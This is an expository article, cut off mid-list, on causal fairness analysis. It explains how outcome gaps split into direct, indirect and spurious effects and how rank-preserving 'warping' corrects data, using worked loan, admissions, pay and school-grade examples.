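# Warped and partially warped features in causal fairness analysis: separating direct, indirect and spurious discrimination

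## Causal graphs and the three routes from a protected attribute to an outcome

Causal fairness analysis is a branch of research on discrimination and machine learning. Researchers use a model of cause and effect to work out why outcomes differ between groups, such as men and women. Group membership may affect the outcome directly, or it may affect something else, such as income, which then affects the outcome. The groups may also differ in a third respect, such as age, that group membership did not cause but that matters for the outcome. Researchers call these direct, indirect and spurious effects, and much of their work is measuring them separately and correcting data for the ones people judge unfair.

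Warping is one such correction. An analyst replaces each feature that group membership affects with an estimate of its value in a world where membership has no causal effect on the outcome. A feature is partially warped when group membership affects it through several causal routes and the analyst has removed the effects of only some of them. Both terms describe changes the analyst makes to the data, not distortions caused by discrimination. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, call the imagined world "fictitious, normatively desired" (FiND).

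### A loan example

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a mortgage. It knows each applicant's gender, age, career and income, and for past customers it also knows whether they repaid. This example adapts one in *Privilege Scores* (Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues, 2025).

Gender is the protected attribute (A), a characteristic that should not put people at a disadvantage. Repayment is the outcome (Y). Career and income are mediators (M1 and M2) because gender affects them and they affect repayment. Social norms steer women and men towards different careers, and employers may pay them differently for the same job. Age is a confounder (C). It affects repayment, and although gender does not cause age, the two can be associated, for example if the bank's male applicants tend to be older than its female ones.

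A causal graph is a drawing of these relations. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first variable may directly influence the second. The arrows never lead round in a circle, which is why the literature speaks of directed acyclic graphs. A dashed line with two heads marks an association that comes from causes outside the graph. In the loan example, three kinds of route link gender to repayment:

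- direct: A → Y
- indirect: A → M1 → Y, A → M2 → Y and A → M1 → M2 → Y
- spurious: A ↔ C → Y, along with the longer versions in which age affects career or income first

Gender reaches income twice here, once by way of career and once on its own. That double influence is what makes partial warping necessary.

In a causal graph, leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one. As Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) point out in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, an arrow only allows for an influence, which may be zero, while a missing arrow rules the influence out. Because it is hard to decide this for every pair of variables, they also propose a coarser template, the standard fairness model. The analyst sorts the variables into the protected attribute, the confounders, the mediators and the outcome, and need not specify how the confounders affect one another or how the mediators do. The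 analyst must still judge whether these groups share hidden common causes, and the basic form of the template assumes that they do not.

Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If the bank had no record of careers, any effect of career on repayment that does not pass through income would appear in the arrow from gender to repayment, and an analyst could easily mistake it for direct discrimination.

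### Equations, interventions and counterfactuals

A structural causal model adds equations to the graph. Each variable is a function of its parents, meaning the variables with arrows into it, and of a noise term U that stands for everything the model leaves out:

A = f_A(U_A)

C = f_C(U_C)

M1 = f_1(A, C, U_1)

M2 = f_2(A, C, M1, U_2)

Y = f_Y(A, C, M1, M2, U_Y)

If gender and age are associated among applicants, their noise terms U_A and U_C are correlated. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2023), in *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, write out such a system for a German credit dataset, with loan size and the applicant's savings as the mediators. Analysts usually have the data and a graph they are willing to defend, but they rarely know the functions themselves.

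An intervention replaces one equation with a constant and leaves the others alone. Setting everyone's gender to male, coded 1, means striking out the first equation and writing

A = 1

in its place. Career, income and repayment then change as their equations dictate, but age stays as it was. This differs from picking out the men in the data. The men may be older than the women, so a comparison of actual men with actual women mixes the consequences of gender with those of age.

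A counterfactual applies an intervention to one particular person. Let u stand for all of that person's noise terms. Then

Y_a(u)

is the outcome that person would have had with A set to a. A university admissions model from Plečko and Bareinboim is small enough to work through by hand. A is gender (0 for women, 1 for men), M is the department an applicant chooses (0 for arts and humanities, 1 for sciences) and Y is admission. There is no confounder. The noise terms are random numbers between 0 and 1, with U_M standing for an applicant's leaning away from or towards science and U_Y for the impression left at interview:

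M = 1 if U_M < 0.5 + 0.2A, otherwise 0

Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.1 + 0.7M, otherwise 0

A woman with U_M = 0.6 and U_Y = 0.5 applies to the arts because her U_M is above the science threshold of 0.5. The arts require a U_Y below 0.1, so the university rejects her. If A were set to 1 and her noise terms stayed the same, the science threshold would rise to 0.7 and she would apply there instead. Her U_Y is below the science cutoff of 0.8, so she would get in. Nobody can observe both results for the same person, so counterfactual claims always depend on assumptions as well as data.

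### One gap, several mechanisms

In this model, 50% of women and 70% of men choose science. Science admits 80% of its applicants and the arts admit 10%, so the university admits 45% of women and 59% of men. The outcome gap, the difference in average outcome between the two groups, is 14 percentage points. Plečko and Bareinboim chose the coefficients to match the gap in a well-known set of admissions data from the University of California, Berkeley.

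They then imagine that rejected applicants sue, and that the applicants' experts offer the court a rival model. Department choice works as before, but the probability of admission is now 0.1 + 0.14A, so the university considers gender and ignores the department.

| Model | Women admitted | Men admitted | Gap | Gap within each department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department alone affects admission | 45% | 59% | 14 points | 0 |
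| Gender alone directly affects admission | 10% | 24% | 14 points | 14 points |

Both models produce the same 14-point gap, but it runs entirely through a mediator in the first and is entirely direct in the second. A court that knew only the size of the gap could not tell a university that never considers gender from one that considers little else. The overall admission rates differ, but raising the constant in the second model from 0.1 to 0.45 makes them match as well. Plečko and Bareinboim prove more generally that a model can lack a direct, indirect or spurious route and still produce a gap, because the gap combines the contributions of the other two routes.

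The last column of the table suggests comparing men and women within departments. This works for these two models because the graph has no hidden common cause of department choice and admission. The data alone cannot guarantee that no such cause exists.

Different mechanisms can also produce the same data, so no breakdown of that data can separate them. The first model's numbers could also arise if M were a variable that gender does not cause, such as age group, and were associated with gender only because of who happened to apply. The table of A, M and Y would be identical, but the route would be spurious. Setting everyone's gender to male would raise the women's admission rate by 14 points in the original model and would have no effect in this one. Only outside knowledge, in this case that gender does not make people older, can settle which model is right. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a theorem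 that counterfactual probabilities can almost never be recovered from observed data without further assumptions.

Courts in Broward County, Florida, used a risk score called COMPAS to predict reoffending, and it classed non-white people as high-risk 9 percentage points more often than white people. Plečko and Bareinboim list three possible sources of the difference: the association of race with age and gender, the effect of race on juvenile and prior offence counts, and a direct effect of race on the prediction. Any mixture of these could produce the 9-point difference.

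### Equal rates, and leaving the attribute out

Two simple remedies avoid causal questions, and neither gets very far. One is demographic parity, which requires the rate of favourable outcomes to be equal in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | A = 0)

Demographic parity requires an outcome gap of zero. The causal literature calls this gap "total variation", and sometimes uses "demographic parity" for the gap as well as for the requirement.

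The gap between two groups can be zero because separate causal effects cancel out. Suppose the university in the first model raises its base admission rate from 10% to 20% and then lowers every man's chance of admission by 14 percentage points. Women now get into the arts at a rate of 20% and into science at 90%, and men at 6% and 76%. Since more men apply to science, the overall rate is 55% for both sexes. Demographic parity holds, even though the university discriminates against men within each department. Plečko and Bareinboim show that prediction models have the same problem, and that training a model until its gap is zero is almost never enough to control the separate causal effects.

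The other remedy is to delete the protected attribute from the model's inputs, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. Its effect depends on the mechanism, which nobody knows. In the first admissions model, a predictor trained on department alone predicts an 80% chance of admission for science applicants and 10% for the rest, so the full 14-point gender gap remains. In the rival model, the same deletion shrinks the gap in predictions to about 0.6 points. A small gap remains because men choose science more often, which makes department a weak proxy for gender even though department does not affect admission in that model.

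A bank that deletes gender is in a similar position, because career and income remain among the inputs and still reflect any effect gender had on them. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl distinguish their proposal from unawareness on this basis. In the FiND world, a person keeps their gender or ethnicity, but its effects on other features and on the outcome are removed. They add that income might also predict the outcome differently in such a world, so a model trained on real data could be the wrong one to use even with corrected inputs.

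### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

In anti-discrimination law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. The usual test is whether a similarly situated person from another group would have fared better. Plečko and Bareinboim read this as a question about the direct effect, since the test changes the attribute and holds everything else fixed. The relevant effect is the one on the decision. A direct arrow from gender to repayment represents a fact or an assumption about borrowers, and disparate treatment occurs only if the bank uses gender to decide who gets a loan.

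Disparate impact covers practices that are neutral on their face but fall more heavily on one group, so it also involves indirect and spurious effects. Such practices can be defended on grounds of business necessity. A lender may be allowed to use income, even though gender affects it, because income is relevant to whether people repay. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, defines disparate-impact liability as applying to policies that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification.

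The disparate impact doctrine has recently weakened in American lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed it from the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, and in October two organisations sued over the change. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, according to Berry (2026), *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Liability remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*.

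In the February 2023 version of their work, Plečko and Bareinboim place the two doctrines at the ends of a spectrum. At one end, the law requires only that the protected attribute have no direct effect, and at the other, that it have no effect at all. Business necessity determines where a given case falls between them. Bareinboim and Plecko (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, a conference tutorial with the same title as the paper, give the example of a pay gap between men and women in US census data. A jury might accept the part of the gap that comes from education and reject the parts that come from gender itself or from age. To do so, it would need to know how large each part is.

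## Splitting an outcome gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts

Zhang and Bareinboim's *Fairness in Decision-Making* (2018) gives a formula for measuring the three parts, and Plečko and Bareinboim later built a wider framework around it. The formula expresses the outcome gap as a combination of direct, indirect and spurious terms. Each term is zero if the causal graph has no path of that kind, so a direct term clearly different from zero is evidence of a direct effect. Researchers have since extended the formula to generative models.

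The formula relies on the standard fairness model, which allows these connections:

- A → Y
- A → M and M → Y
- C → M and C → Y
- A ↔ C

C and M can each stand for many variables or none. Hidden common causes may link A and C but no other pair. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the three terms don't depend on the arrows within C and within M, which the model leaves unspecified.

### Four averages

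Take women as group 0 and men as group 1. E[ ] stands for an average, and the condition after the vertical bar tells which group the average covers. Y(A=1) is the outcome after an intervention that sets A to 1. The three terms are:

DE = E[Y(A=1, M as under A=0) | A=0] − E[Y(A=0) | A=0]

IE = E[Y(A=1, M as under A=0) | A=0] − E[Y(A=1) | A=0]

SE = E[Y(A=1) | A=0] − E[Y(A=1) | A=1]

The direct effect (DE) is the change in women's average outcome if gender were set to male only in the arrow from gender to the outcome, while their careers and incomes stayed as they are. The indirect effect (IE) compares that hypothetical case with one in which their careers and incomes also took the values they would have had if the women had been men. The spurious effect (SE) compares women, with gender set to male throughout, with actual men. Since gender is male in both groups, any remaining difference must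 come from confounders such as age.

The expression "Y(A=1, M as under A=0)" is a nested counterfactual. It sets A to 1 for the outcome and to 0 for the mediators, which no experiment on real people could do.

Two of the averages need no imagination. Setting a woman's gender to female changes nothing, so E[Y(A=0) | A=0] is simply women's observed average, and E[Y(A=1) | A=1] is men's. To get from one to the other, add and subtract the two imaginary averages:

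gap = E[Y | A=1] − E[Y | A=0]

= (E[Y(A=1, M as under A=0) | A=0] − E[Y | A=0])

+ (E[Y(A=1) | A=0] − E[Y(A=1, M as under A=0) | A=0])

+ (E[Y | A=1] − E[Y(A=1) | A=0])

= DE − IE − SE

IE and SE have minus signs because they are measured in the opposite direction from DE. DE follows a change from female to male. IE follows the mediators from their values under "male" back to their values under "female", and SE subtracts men's average from women's. If men do better because they have higher incomes, IE is negative, and subtracting it adds to the gap. Quoting DE, −IE and −SE is usually easier, since these add up to the gap.

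A small example makes this concrete. Let C be age, M income and Y a credit score, each on an arbitrary scale, with noise terms that average zero:

M = A + 0.5C

Y = 2A + 3M + C

Suppose the average of C is 1.0 among women and 1.4 among men.

| Situation | Average M | Average Y | Change in Y from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women as they are | 0.5 | 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 | |
| Women, with A set to 1 for the score only | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2 (direct) |
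| Women, with A set to 1 for income too | 1.5 | 7.5 | 3 (indirect) |
| Men as they are | 1.7 | 8.5 | 1 (spurious) |

So DE = 2, IE = −3 and SE = −1, and the gap of 6 points splits into 2 direct, 3 indirect and 1 spurious. The spurious point comes from men's higher age, which adds 0.4 to their score independently of income and another 0.6 by raising their income. The 0.6 counts as spurious even though it passes through a mediator, because it starts from age, not gender.

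### Estimating the terms from data

Real data contain the first and last rows of the table but not the middle two. To estimate those, the analyst must assume that the standard fairness model is right. This means that gender does not cause the confounders. It also means that, among people with the same confounders, gender is unrelated to any other causes of the mediators and the outcome, and the mediators are likewise unrelated to any other causes of the outcome.

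The last of these assumptions is easy to overlook. In the earlier university model, only the department affected admission. Suppose the university instead ignores the department and tests each applicant's leaning towards science, U_M. It gives an 80% chance of admission to women with a U_M below 0.5 and men with a U_M below 0.7, and a 10% chance to everyone else. The applicants with an 80% chance are exactly those who choose science, so the records of gender, department and admission look the same as before. But the 14-point gap is now entirely direct, because the university applies a different threshold to each sex and the department has no effect. An analyst using the estimation formula would classify the gap as indirect in both cases. Plečko and Bareinboim show that when the mediator and the outcome have a hidden common cause, an analyst can still estimate the total causal effect, but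 not how it divides into direct and indirect parts. Sometimes the analyst can at least calculate bounds on those parts.

If the assumptions hold, observed averages can replace the imaginary ones. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, derive the replacement for effects averaged over the whole population, and the same steps work for women alone. First divide the women by their confounders c, and then by their mediators m. Within each cell, the quantity needed is the outcome these women would have if the outcome equation treated them as men with mediators m. Since no hidden cause separates them from men with the same c and m, those men's average outcome can stand in for it:

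E[Y(A=1, M as under A=0) | A=0] = Σ E[Y | A=1, c, m] × P(m | A=0, c) × P(c | A=0)

Here Σ means adding up over all combinations of c and m. In effect, the analyst looks up, for each woman, the average outcome of men with her age, career and income, and then averages the results. For the other imaginary quantity, the analyst matches on age alone and lets the men's careers and incomes be whatever they are:

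E[Y(A=1) | A=0] = Σ E[Y | A=1, c] × P(c | A=0)

DE, IE and SE follow by subtraction.

The data must include men comparable to each woman, a requirement statisticians call overlap. If the women in a certain low-paid career have no male counterparts, any estimate for them must come from extrapolation. With many variables, exact matches become rare, so analysts fit a regression or a machine learning model to predict the averages. Plečko and Bareinboim provide an R package, faircause, that does this. They also recommend repeating the calculation on resampled data to get a confidence interval for each term.

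The formula gives averages for a group, or for people in it who share the same confounder values. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that data and a graph alone are not, in general, enough to recover one individual's effects.

The direct effect also depends on which group it is averaged over, and it can be zero even when a direct route exists. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a startup that favours men by 20 percentage points among younger applicants and women by 20 points among older ones. Half of all applicants are older, so the direct effect averaged over everyone is zero, although the company considers gender in every decision. Female applicants tend to be younger, so the direct effect averaged over women is 3.6 points in favour of men. The full 20 points appear only when the effect is calculated separately for each age group.

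### When routes interact

In the credit score example, the direct arrow was worth 2 points whatever a person's income. Suppose now that income counts for more if the applicant is a man:

Y = 2A + 3M + AM + C

Women's average score is still 2.5. Setting A to 1 in the score equation raises the average to 5, so the direct part is 2.5. Letting income respond as well raises it to 9, so the indirect part is 4. An analyst could equally well change income first. The average then rises from 2.5 to 5.5, so the indirect part is 3. Setting A to 1 in the score equation then raises it to 9, so the direct part is 3.5.

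Both calculations are correct and add up to 6.5. They differ in whether they count one point as direct or indirect. That point appears only when someone has both the higher income and the male value in the score equation. However much data we have, we cannot assign it to one route. Plečko and Bareinboim suggest averaging the two orders, which gives 3 direct and 3.5 indirect here. This avoids an arbitrary choice of order, but splitting the point in half is also a convention.

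The spurious part also depends on the starting point when the model has an interaction. The gap is now 7.7, of which 1.2 is spurious if the calculation starts from women and 1.0 if it starts from men. In a model without interactions, such as the original example, none of these choices matters.

### Separating individual mediators and confounders

A court or a bank may need more detail than three totals. In the COMPAS data, Plečko and Bareinboim estimate an indirect effect of −5.3 percentage points, through juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge, and a spurious effect of −4.3 points, through age and gender. The formula subtracts both effects, so these negative values widen the gap in high-risk ratings between non-white and white people. (Subtracting them from the 9-point gap would not give the direct effect, because this indirect estimate is for non-white people and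 the formula with this spurious term needs one for white people.) They then imagine a judge who permits the use of age, prior offences and charge degree, perhaps on grounds of business necessity, but not of juvenile offences or gender, so the indirect and spurious totals each mix permitted and forbidden influences.

To split the indirect part, Berarducci and colleagues put the mediators in causal order and switch them one at a time. Take a case with no confounders in which career is M1 and income is M2:

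M1 = A

M2 = A + 0.5M1

Y = M1 + 2M2

The whole indirect effect of being male is 4 points. Career's share is the change in the outcome if women had the careers they would have had as men, with their incomes following from those careers as women's incomes do. Career rises by 1 and income by 0.5, so the outcome rises by 2. Setting gender to male along the arrow from gender to income as well raises the outcome by another 2, which is income's share. Career's share thus includes the part of its effect that passes through income, while income's share covers only the effect of gender on income that doesn't pass through career.

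Unlike the three totals, this split depends on the arrows between mediators. An analyst who wrongly put income before career would get different shares. When the mediators do not affect one another, the graph permits more than one order. Berarducci and colleagues prove that the order then does not affect the shares if the model is also linear and the mediators are independent of each other among people with the same protected attribute and confounders.

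For the spurious part, the authors adjust for one confounder after another. Adjusting for age means comparing women and men of the same age and averaging the differences over the ages in the population. If a gap of 10 points falls to 7 after adjustment for age, and to 6 after adjustment for age and region, then age's share is 3 points and region's is 1. If they had adjusted for region first, the shares might have been 2 and 2. They give no condition under which the order does not matter. Their derivation also assumes that no two variables share a hidden cause, which rules out the dashed line between A and C. Their software instead draws arrows from the confounders to the protected attribute, which is awkward for gender because age does not cause it.

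### Pay and family status

Plečko and Bareinboim apply the decomposition to the pay of US government employees in 2018 census data, where men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. The confounders are age, race and nationality, and the mediators are marital and family status, education and information about the job. Averaged over both orders, the direct effect is $9,980 (95% margin ±$1,049) and the indirect effect is $5,126 (±$778).

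The reported spurious effect is −$1,675, give or take $955. The formula subtracts this effect, which would bring the total to almost $16,800. The parts come close to $14,000 only if the figure is added instead, which would mean that differences in age, race and nationality slightly narrow the gap. On that reading, the direct part is about 70% of the gap.

Berarducci and colleagues get two very different results from a revised version of Adult, a standard set of US census records. They used FairMind, a program they built that calculates the effects and has a language model write a report on them. The outcome is an income of $50,000 or less, and the gap is how much more common this is among women than men. They average the effects over the whole population.

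| | First analysis | Second analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Confounders | Education | Family relationship, native country |
| Mediators | Weekly hours | Weekly hours, occupation |
| Gap | About 19 points | 17.4 points |
| Direct contribution | About 16 points | −0.5 points |
| Indirect contribution | About 3 points together with spurious | 1.0 points |
| Spurious contribution | See above | 16.8 points |

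The first analysis suggests that women's lower incomes are mostly a direct effect of gender. The second attributes 97% of the gap to confounding, almost all of it through family relationship, and Berarducci and colleagues conclude that it shows no substantial discrimination. That conclusion depends on treating family relationship as a confounder, which assumes that gender does not affect it. Plečko and Bareinboim instead treated marital and family status as mediators. If gender influences people's family roles, at least some of the 16.8 points belong to the indirect part. The same doubt applies to education, the confounder in the first analysis.

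Overlap between the groups is also a problem. The original Adult data has "husband" and "wife" as categories of family relationship, and hardly any women are recorded as husbands, but the formula requires the incomes of women in that category. FairMind adds an artificial observation to every possible combination of values, so it always produces a number, but when a combination contains almost no real people, the number depends more on the artificial observations than on them. The gap itself should not depend on the choice of confounders. It may have moved from 19 to 17.4 points because FairMind calculates it from a fitted statistical model and not directly from the two groups' averages.

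### Race, mortgages and school grades

*Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* (Kohankhaki, Raza and colleagues, 2024) looks at race instead of gender. In the Adult data, white people are 10.4 points more likely than others to earn over $50,000. Of that gap, 1.5 points are direct, 3.2 run through mediators such as education and occupation, and 5.7 come from age, sex and marital status.

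The second dataset covers 466,566 home loans in Washington State in 2016. Acceptance rates for Asian and non-Asian applicants differ by only half a percentage point, a gap that would probably pass a check for equal rates. The decomposition gives a direct effect of 3.0 points in favour of non-Asian applicants. Differences in income and loan amount offset 0.9 points of it, and confounders such as the type of loan and property offset another 1.7. Between white applicants and all others, the gap is 4.1 points and the direct effect is again larger, at 5.5 points.

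*Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes* (Ai, 2026) applies the same method to a disability. The data come from a national survey that followed American students from ninth grade. The protected attribute is a diagnosis of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and one outcome is the average grade in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The confounders are race, sex, family socioeconomic status, and the student's science identity and educational expectations in ninth grade. The mediators are enrolment in three mathematics courses and membership of a science club or study group, all by eleventh grade.

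Among 14,600 students, those with ADHD had grades 0.670 standard deviations lower than the rest. The direct part was −0.424 (about 63% of the gap), the indirect part −0.102 and the spurious part −0.144. The gap in a second outcome, how strongly students identified with science in eleventh grade, was only about 0.07 standard deviations, and none of its three parts was statistically significant.

Ai tested the result for grades by leaving out students whose characteristics made a diagnosis unusually likely or unlikely, which changed the estimates by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Ai also found that a hidden confounder would have to explain about 14% of the remaining variation in both diagnosis and grades to reduce the estimated effect to zero. By comparison, sex, the measured variable most closely linked to diagnosis, explained 1.7% of the variation in diagnosis, and socioeconomic status,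 the strongest predictor of grades, explained 7.8% of the variation in grades.

These figures are reassuring, but they do not show whether Ai sorted the variables correctly. Many children receive an ADHD diagnosis well before ninth grade, so the diagnosis could have lowered their educational expectations by then. In that case, some of the spurious part is really an indirect effect.

### What "direct" means when mediators are missing

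Ai's direct effect is what remains after accounting for three mathematics courses and a science club. A diagnosis might also change what teachers expect of a student, or lead the school to place the student in special education. The data include neither, so any effect they have on grades is counted as direct. Ai acknowledges this and suggests adding teachers' perceptions and special education practices as mediators in future work. The test for hidden confounders doesn't address this problem, because the missing mediators are consequences of the diagnosis rather than confounders.

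The credit score example shows the size of the problem. If the bank had no record of income, it would see only

Y = 5A + 2.5C

and would split the gap of 6 into 5 direct, 0 indirect and 1 spurious. Every figure is correct for the variables in the data, and the total effect of gender is still 5. But the direct part has grown from 2 to 5, although nothing about the applicants or the score has changed. A missing confounder does a different kind of damage. Without age, the bank would have to divide all 6 points between the direct and indirect parts, so its estimate of gender's total effect would be wrong as well.

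The analysis of the Washington mortgages includes only income and loan amount as mediators, but lenders also consider credit history and existing debts. If these differ between Asian and non-Asian applicants because of how people have treated them in the past, the resulting difference in acceptance rates counts as direct. The 3-point effect is a good reason to investigate the lenders, but it does not show that any of them took race into account. The same caution applies to the census data. Plečko and Bareinboim's procedure treats a direct effect clearly different from zero as evidence of disparate treatment, but an employer could reply that the $9,980 reflects some feature of the job that the census did not record.

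An analyst who studies a prediction model instead of people's pay or grades can avoid this difficulty. The model's developer knows all its inputs, and if the analyst includes them all, no mediator between gender and the prediction is missing. A direct effect on the prediction then means the model uses gender itself.

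## Warping: replacing a feature with the value of equal rank in a reference group

A bank can use the decomposition to measure how much of a gap arises through each route, but it still has to decide what to offer the next applicant. If gender has lowered a woman's income, and the lower income has lowered her credit score, neither figure is a neutral basis for that decision. Warping replaces both figures with estimates of what they would be if gender had no effect on them.

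### Who counts as equal

In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann and colleagues base their case for this on Aristotle's principle that fairness means treating equals equally and unequals unequally. No two people are equal in every respect, so someone has to decide which differences matter for the task at hand. For income tax it is earnings, and people who earn more may fairly pay a higher rate. For a loan it could be the probability of repayment. The paper writes a fair treatment t as

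t = s(w)

where w is the person's value on the relevant quantity and s is a rule that never changes direction. A bank whose offers improve with the probability of repayment, for example, must not make a worse offer to someone whose probability is higher.

Suppose a woman and a man differ only in gender. If gender has no effect on repayment, they are equally likely to repay, and a bank that offers them different terms treats equals unequally. But if being a woman lowers her probability of repayment, perhaps because employers are quicker to dismiss women in a recession, then by Aristotle's principle alone the bank could charge her more.

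Society has to decide whether that difference should count, and it does so through laws that protect gender. Bothmann and colleagues interpret these laws as a decision that society rather than the woman should bear the consequences of her gender. The relevant probability of repayment is then the one she would have in a FiND world, where gender has no direct or indirect effect on repayment. The two applicants are equal in that world, so fairness requires the bank to offer them the same terms.

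The same reasoning applies to people whose records look different. A woman who earns 28 and a man who earns 37 may be equals if she would have earned 37 in the FiND world. Not everyone is equal in the FiND world, though. An applicant who would struggle to repay in both worlds is a poor risk, and the bank may treat her as one.

This account treats accuracy as a condition of fairness, not something to trade against it. If a bank misjudges an applicant's FiND-world probability, it treats her as equal to people who are not her equals. Nobody can observe the FiND world, so the bank has to estimate it from real data. Bothmann and colleagues call the result the warped world. The bank cannot use real repayment records to check whether its estimates are right, because those records come from the world it is trying to correct.

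The argument depends heavily on the decision to remove every effect of gender. Someone who thinks women and men choose their careers freely might want to keep the effect that runs through career. Bothmann and colleagues reply that many current laws forbid disadvantage based on a protected attribute through any path, though they accept that the laws could change.

### Counterfactual fairness

An older proposal also involves an imaginary world, but a different one. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Write Ŷ for the prediction and X for everything else the bank has on record. For a woman with record x, the condition is

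P(Ŷ(A=1) = y | X=x, A=0) = P(Ŷ(A=0) = y | X=x, A=0)

for every possible prediction y. Both sides describe the same woman. The left side is a counterfactual, for which the analyst has to infer her noise terms from her record.

The credit score model from the previous section shows what passes this test. Income there is

M = A + 0.5C

plus noise, where C is age. A woman with C = 1 and an income of 0.8 has a noise term of 0.3, and as a man she would have had an income of 1.8. A prediction that rises with income would therefore have been higher for her as a man, so it fails. A prediction that uses only her age and the noise term passes, since neither would change.

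Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. Because few recorded variables meet that condition, they suggest estimating the noise terms and using them as inputs. They predicted American law students' entrance test scores and earlier grades from race and sex, and kept only the residuals (the actual values minus the predicted ones). A model that used these residuals to predict first-year grades had a typical error of 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the variables, including race and sex.

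They also describe a case in which deleting the protected attribute creates the unfairness. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more dangerously than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges members of this group. If the insurer also knows each driver's race, it can work out how far a preference for red cars reflects aggression rather than taste.

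Under counterfactual fairness, we imagine the woman as a man in a world where men still earn more, rather than as a woman in the FiND world. This changes what the bank should predict. Kusner and colleagues train their model on real outcomes and restrict its inputs, whereas warping also corrects the outcomes. Their definition also doesn't require accuracy, so a bank that gave every applicant the same score would satisfy it.

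Bothmann and colleagues argue that a model trained on warped data is also counterfactually fair. If the woman and her imaginary male counterpart have the same FiND-world features, warping should give them the same values, and the model will make the same prediction for both. They regard counterfactual fairness as necessary but not sufficient, because the prediction must also be accurate for the FiND world.

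Researchers disagree about how much counterfactual fairness adds to simpler criteria. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects this equivalence. A prediction can satisfy counterfactual fairness but not demographic parity when the protected attribute is associated with a confounder. For example, a prediction based on age alone is counterfactually fair, but if the male applicants are older, their average prediction will differ from the women's.

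Rosenblatt also proposes the more concrete goal of preserving the order of individuals within each protected group. Warping relies on the same idea.

### Keeping a person's rank

In *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, Bothmann and colleagues propose removing the arrows that leave gender by keeping each woman's rank among comparable women and giving her the value that a man of the same rank has among comparable men. The simplest way to remove the arrows would be to give everyone the same income, but that would also erase differences that have nothing to do with gender.

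Let women be group 0 and men group 1, with men as the reference group. For a woman with income m and confounders c, the analyst first finds the share of similar women who earn no more than she does:

p = P(M ≤ m | C=c, A=0)

Her warped income m′ is the value that puts a man with the same confounders at the same rank:

P(M ≤ m′ | C=c, A=1) = p

The outcome follows the same pattern, except that income is now one of the things that make people comparable. Her rank q is her position among women with her age and her real income:

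q = P(Y ≤ y | M=m, C=c, A=0)

Her warped outcome y′ has that rank among men with her age and her warped income:

P(Y ≤ y′ | M=m′, C=c, A=1) = q

The analyst must therefore warp income before the outcome. More generally, each variable must be warped after all its parents that gender affects, so if career affects income, career must be warped before income.

The credit score model makes the reason clear. Its outcome equation is

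Y = 2A + 3M + C

plus noise. Take the woman with C = 1 and an income of 0.8, and suppose her score is 3.0. Women her age earn 0.5 on average, so she is 0.3 above the average. Men her age earn 1.5 on average. If incomes are equally spread out in both groups, her warped income is 1.8. Women of her age and real income have an average score of 3.4, so she is 0.4 below them. Men of her age with an income of 1.8 have an average score of 8.4, which makes her warped score 8.0.

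Her score has risen by 5 points, 2 from the direct effect and 3 from the indirect effect. If the analyst had compared her with men who earn 0.8, the result would have been 5.0, which would undo only the direct effect.

The comparison within age groups also matters. If the analyst ranked her among women of all ages and then looked up the income at that rank among men of all ages, her warped income would partly reflect the men's greater age. Gender did not cause the age difference, so warping is not meant to remove its effect.

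### Why rank, and what it cannot show

Matching by rank is an assumption about what would have happened to each person, and no data can confirm it. Suppose two women earn 20 and 30, and two comparable men earn 25 and 40. Matching by rank turns 20 into 25 and 30 into 40. The opposite match, 20 into 40 and 30 into 25, produces the same set of incomes.

Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, make the same assumption in an earlier method and accept that it cannot be tested even in principle. They defend it because it changes the data as little as possible while making the two distributions equal, and leaves everyone's values unchanged if the groups do not differ. It also preserves the order among comparable people, and they think it would be hard to justify demoting someone who has done exceptionally well.

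Bothmann and colleagues also show that part of the result holds even if the assumption about ranks is wrong. If the protected attribute has no association with confounders, as their method assumes, predictions from the adapted data have the same distribution in both groups, however the individuals would really have ranked. The claim about a particular person no longer holds, which is why they call their approach "quasi-individual".

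The assumption can fail if discrimination affects some women more than others. Suppose half of employers underpay women and half do not. Two equally able women of the same age may then have very different incomes. The underpaid one ranks low among women, so warping gives her the income of a low-ranking man. The other ranks high and gets an increase that compensates for underpayment she never experienced. The women's incomes as a group could match the men's exactly, even though the correction has gone to the wrong people.

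### Five steps with residuals

The formulas require the whole distribution of income at each combination of confounders. A bank might have only three female customers aged 41, which is far too few to rank them sensibly. Bothmann and colleagues avoid this by modelling only the average at each age and ranking people by their distance from it. For income, the steps are:

1. Fit one model that predicts income from the confounders among women, f0(c), and another that does so among men, f1(c).
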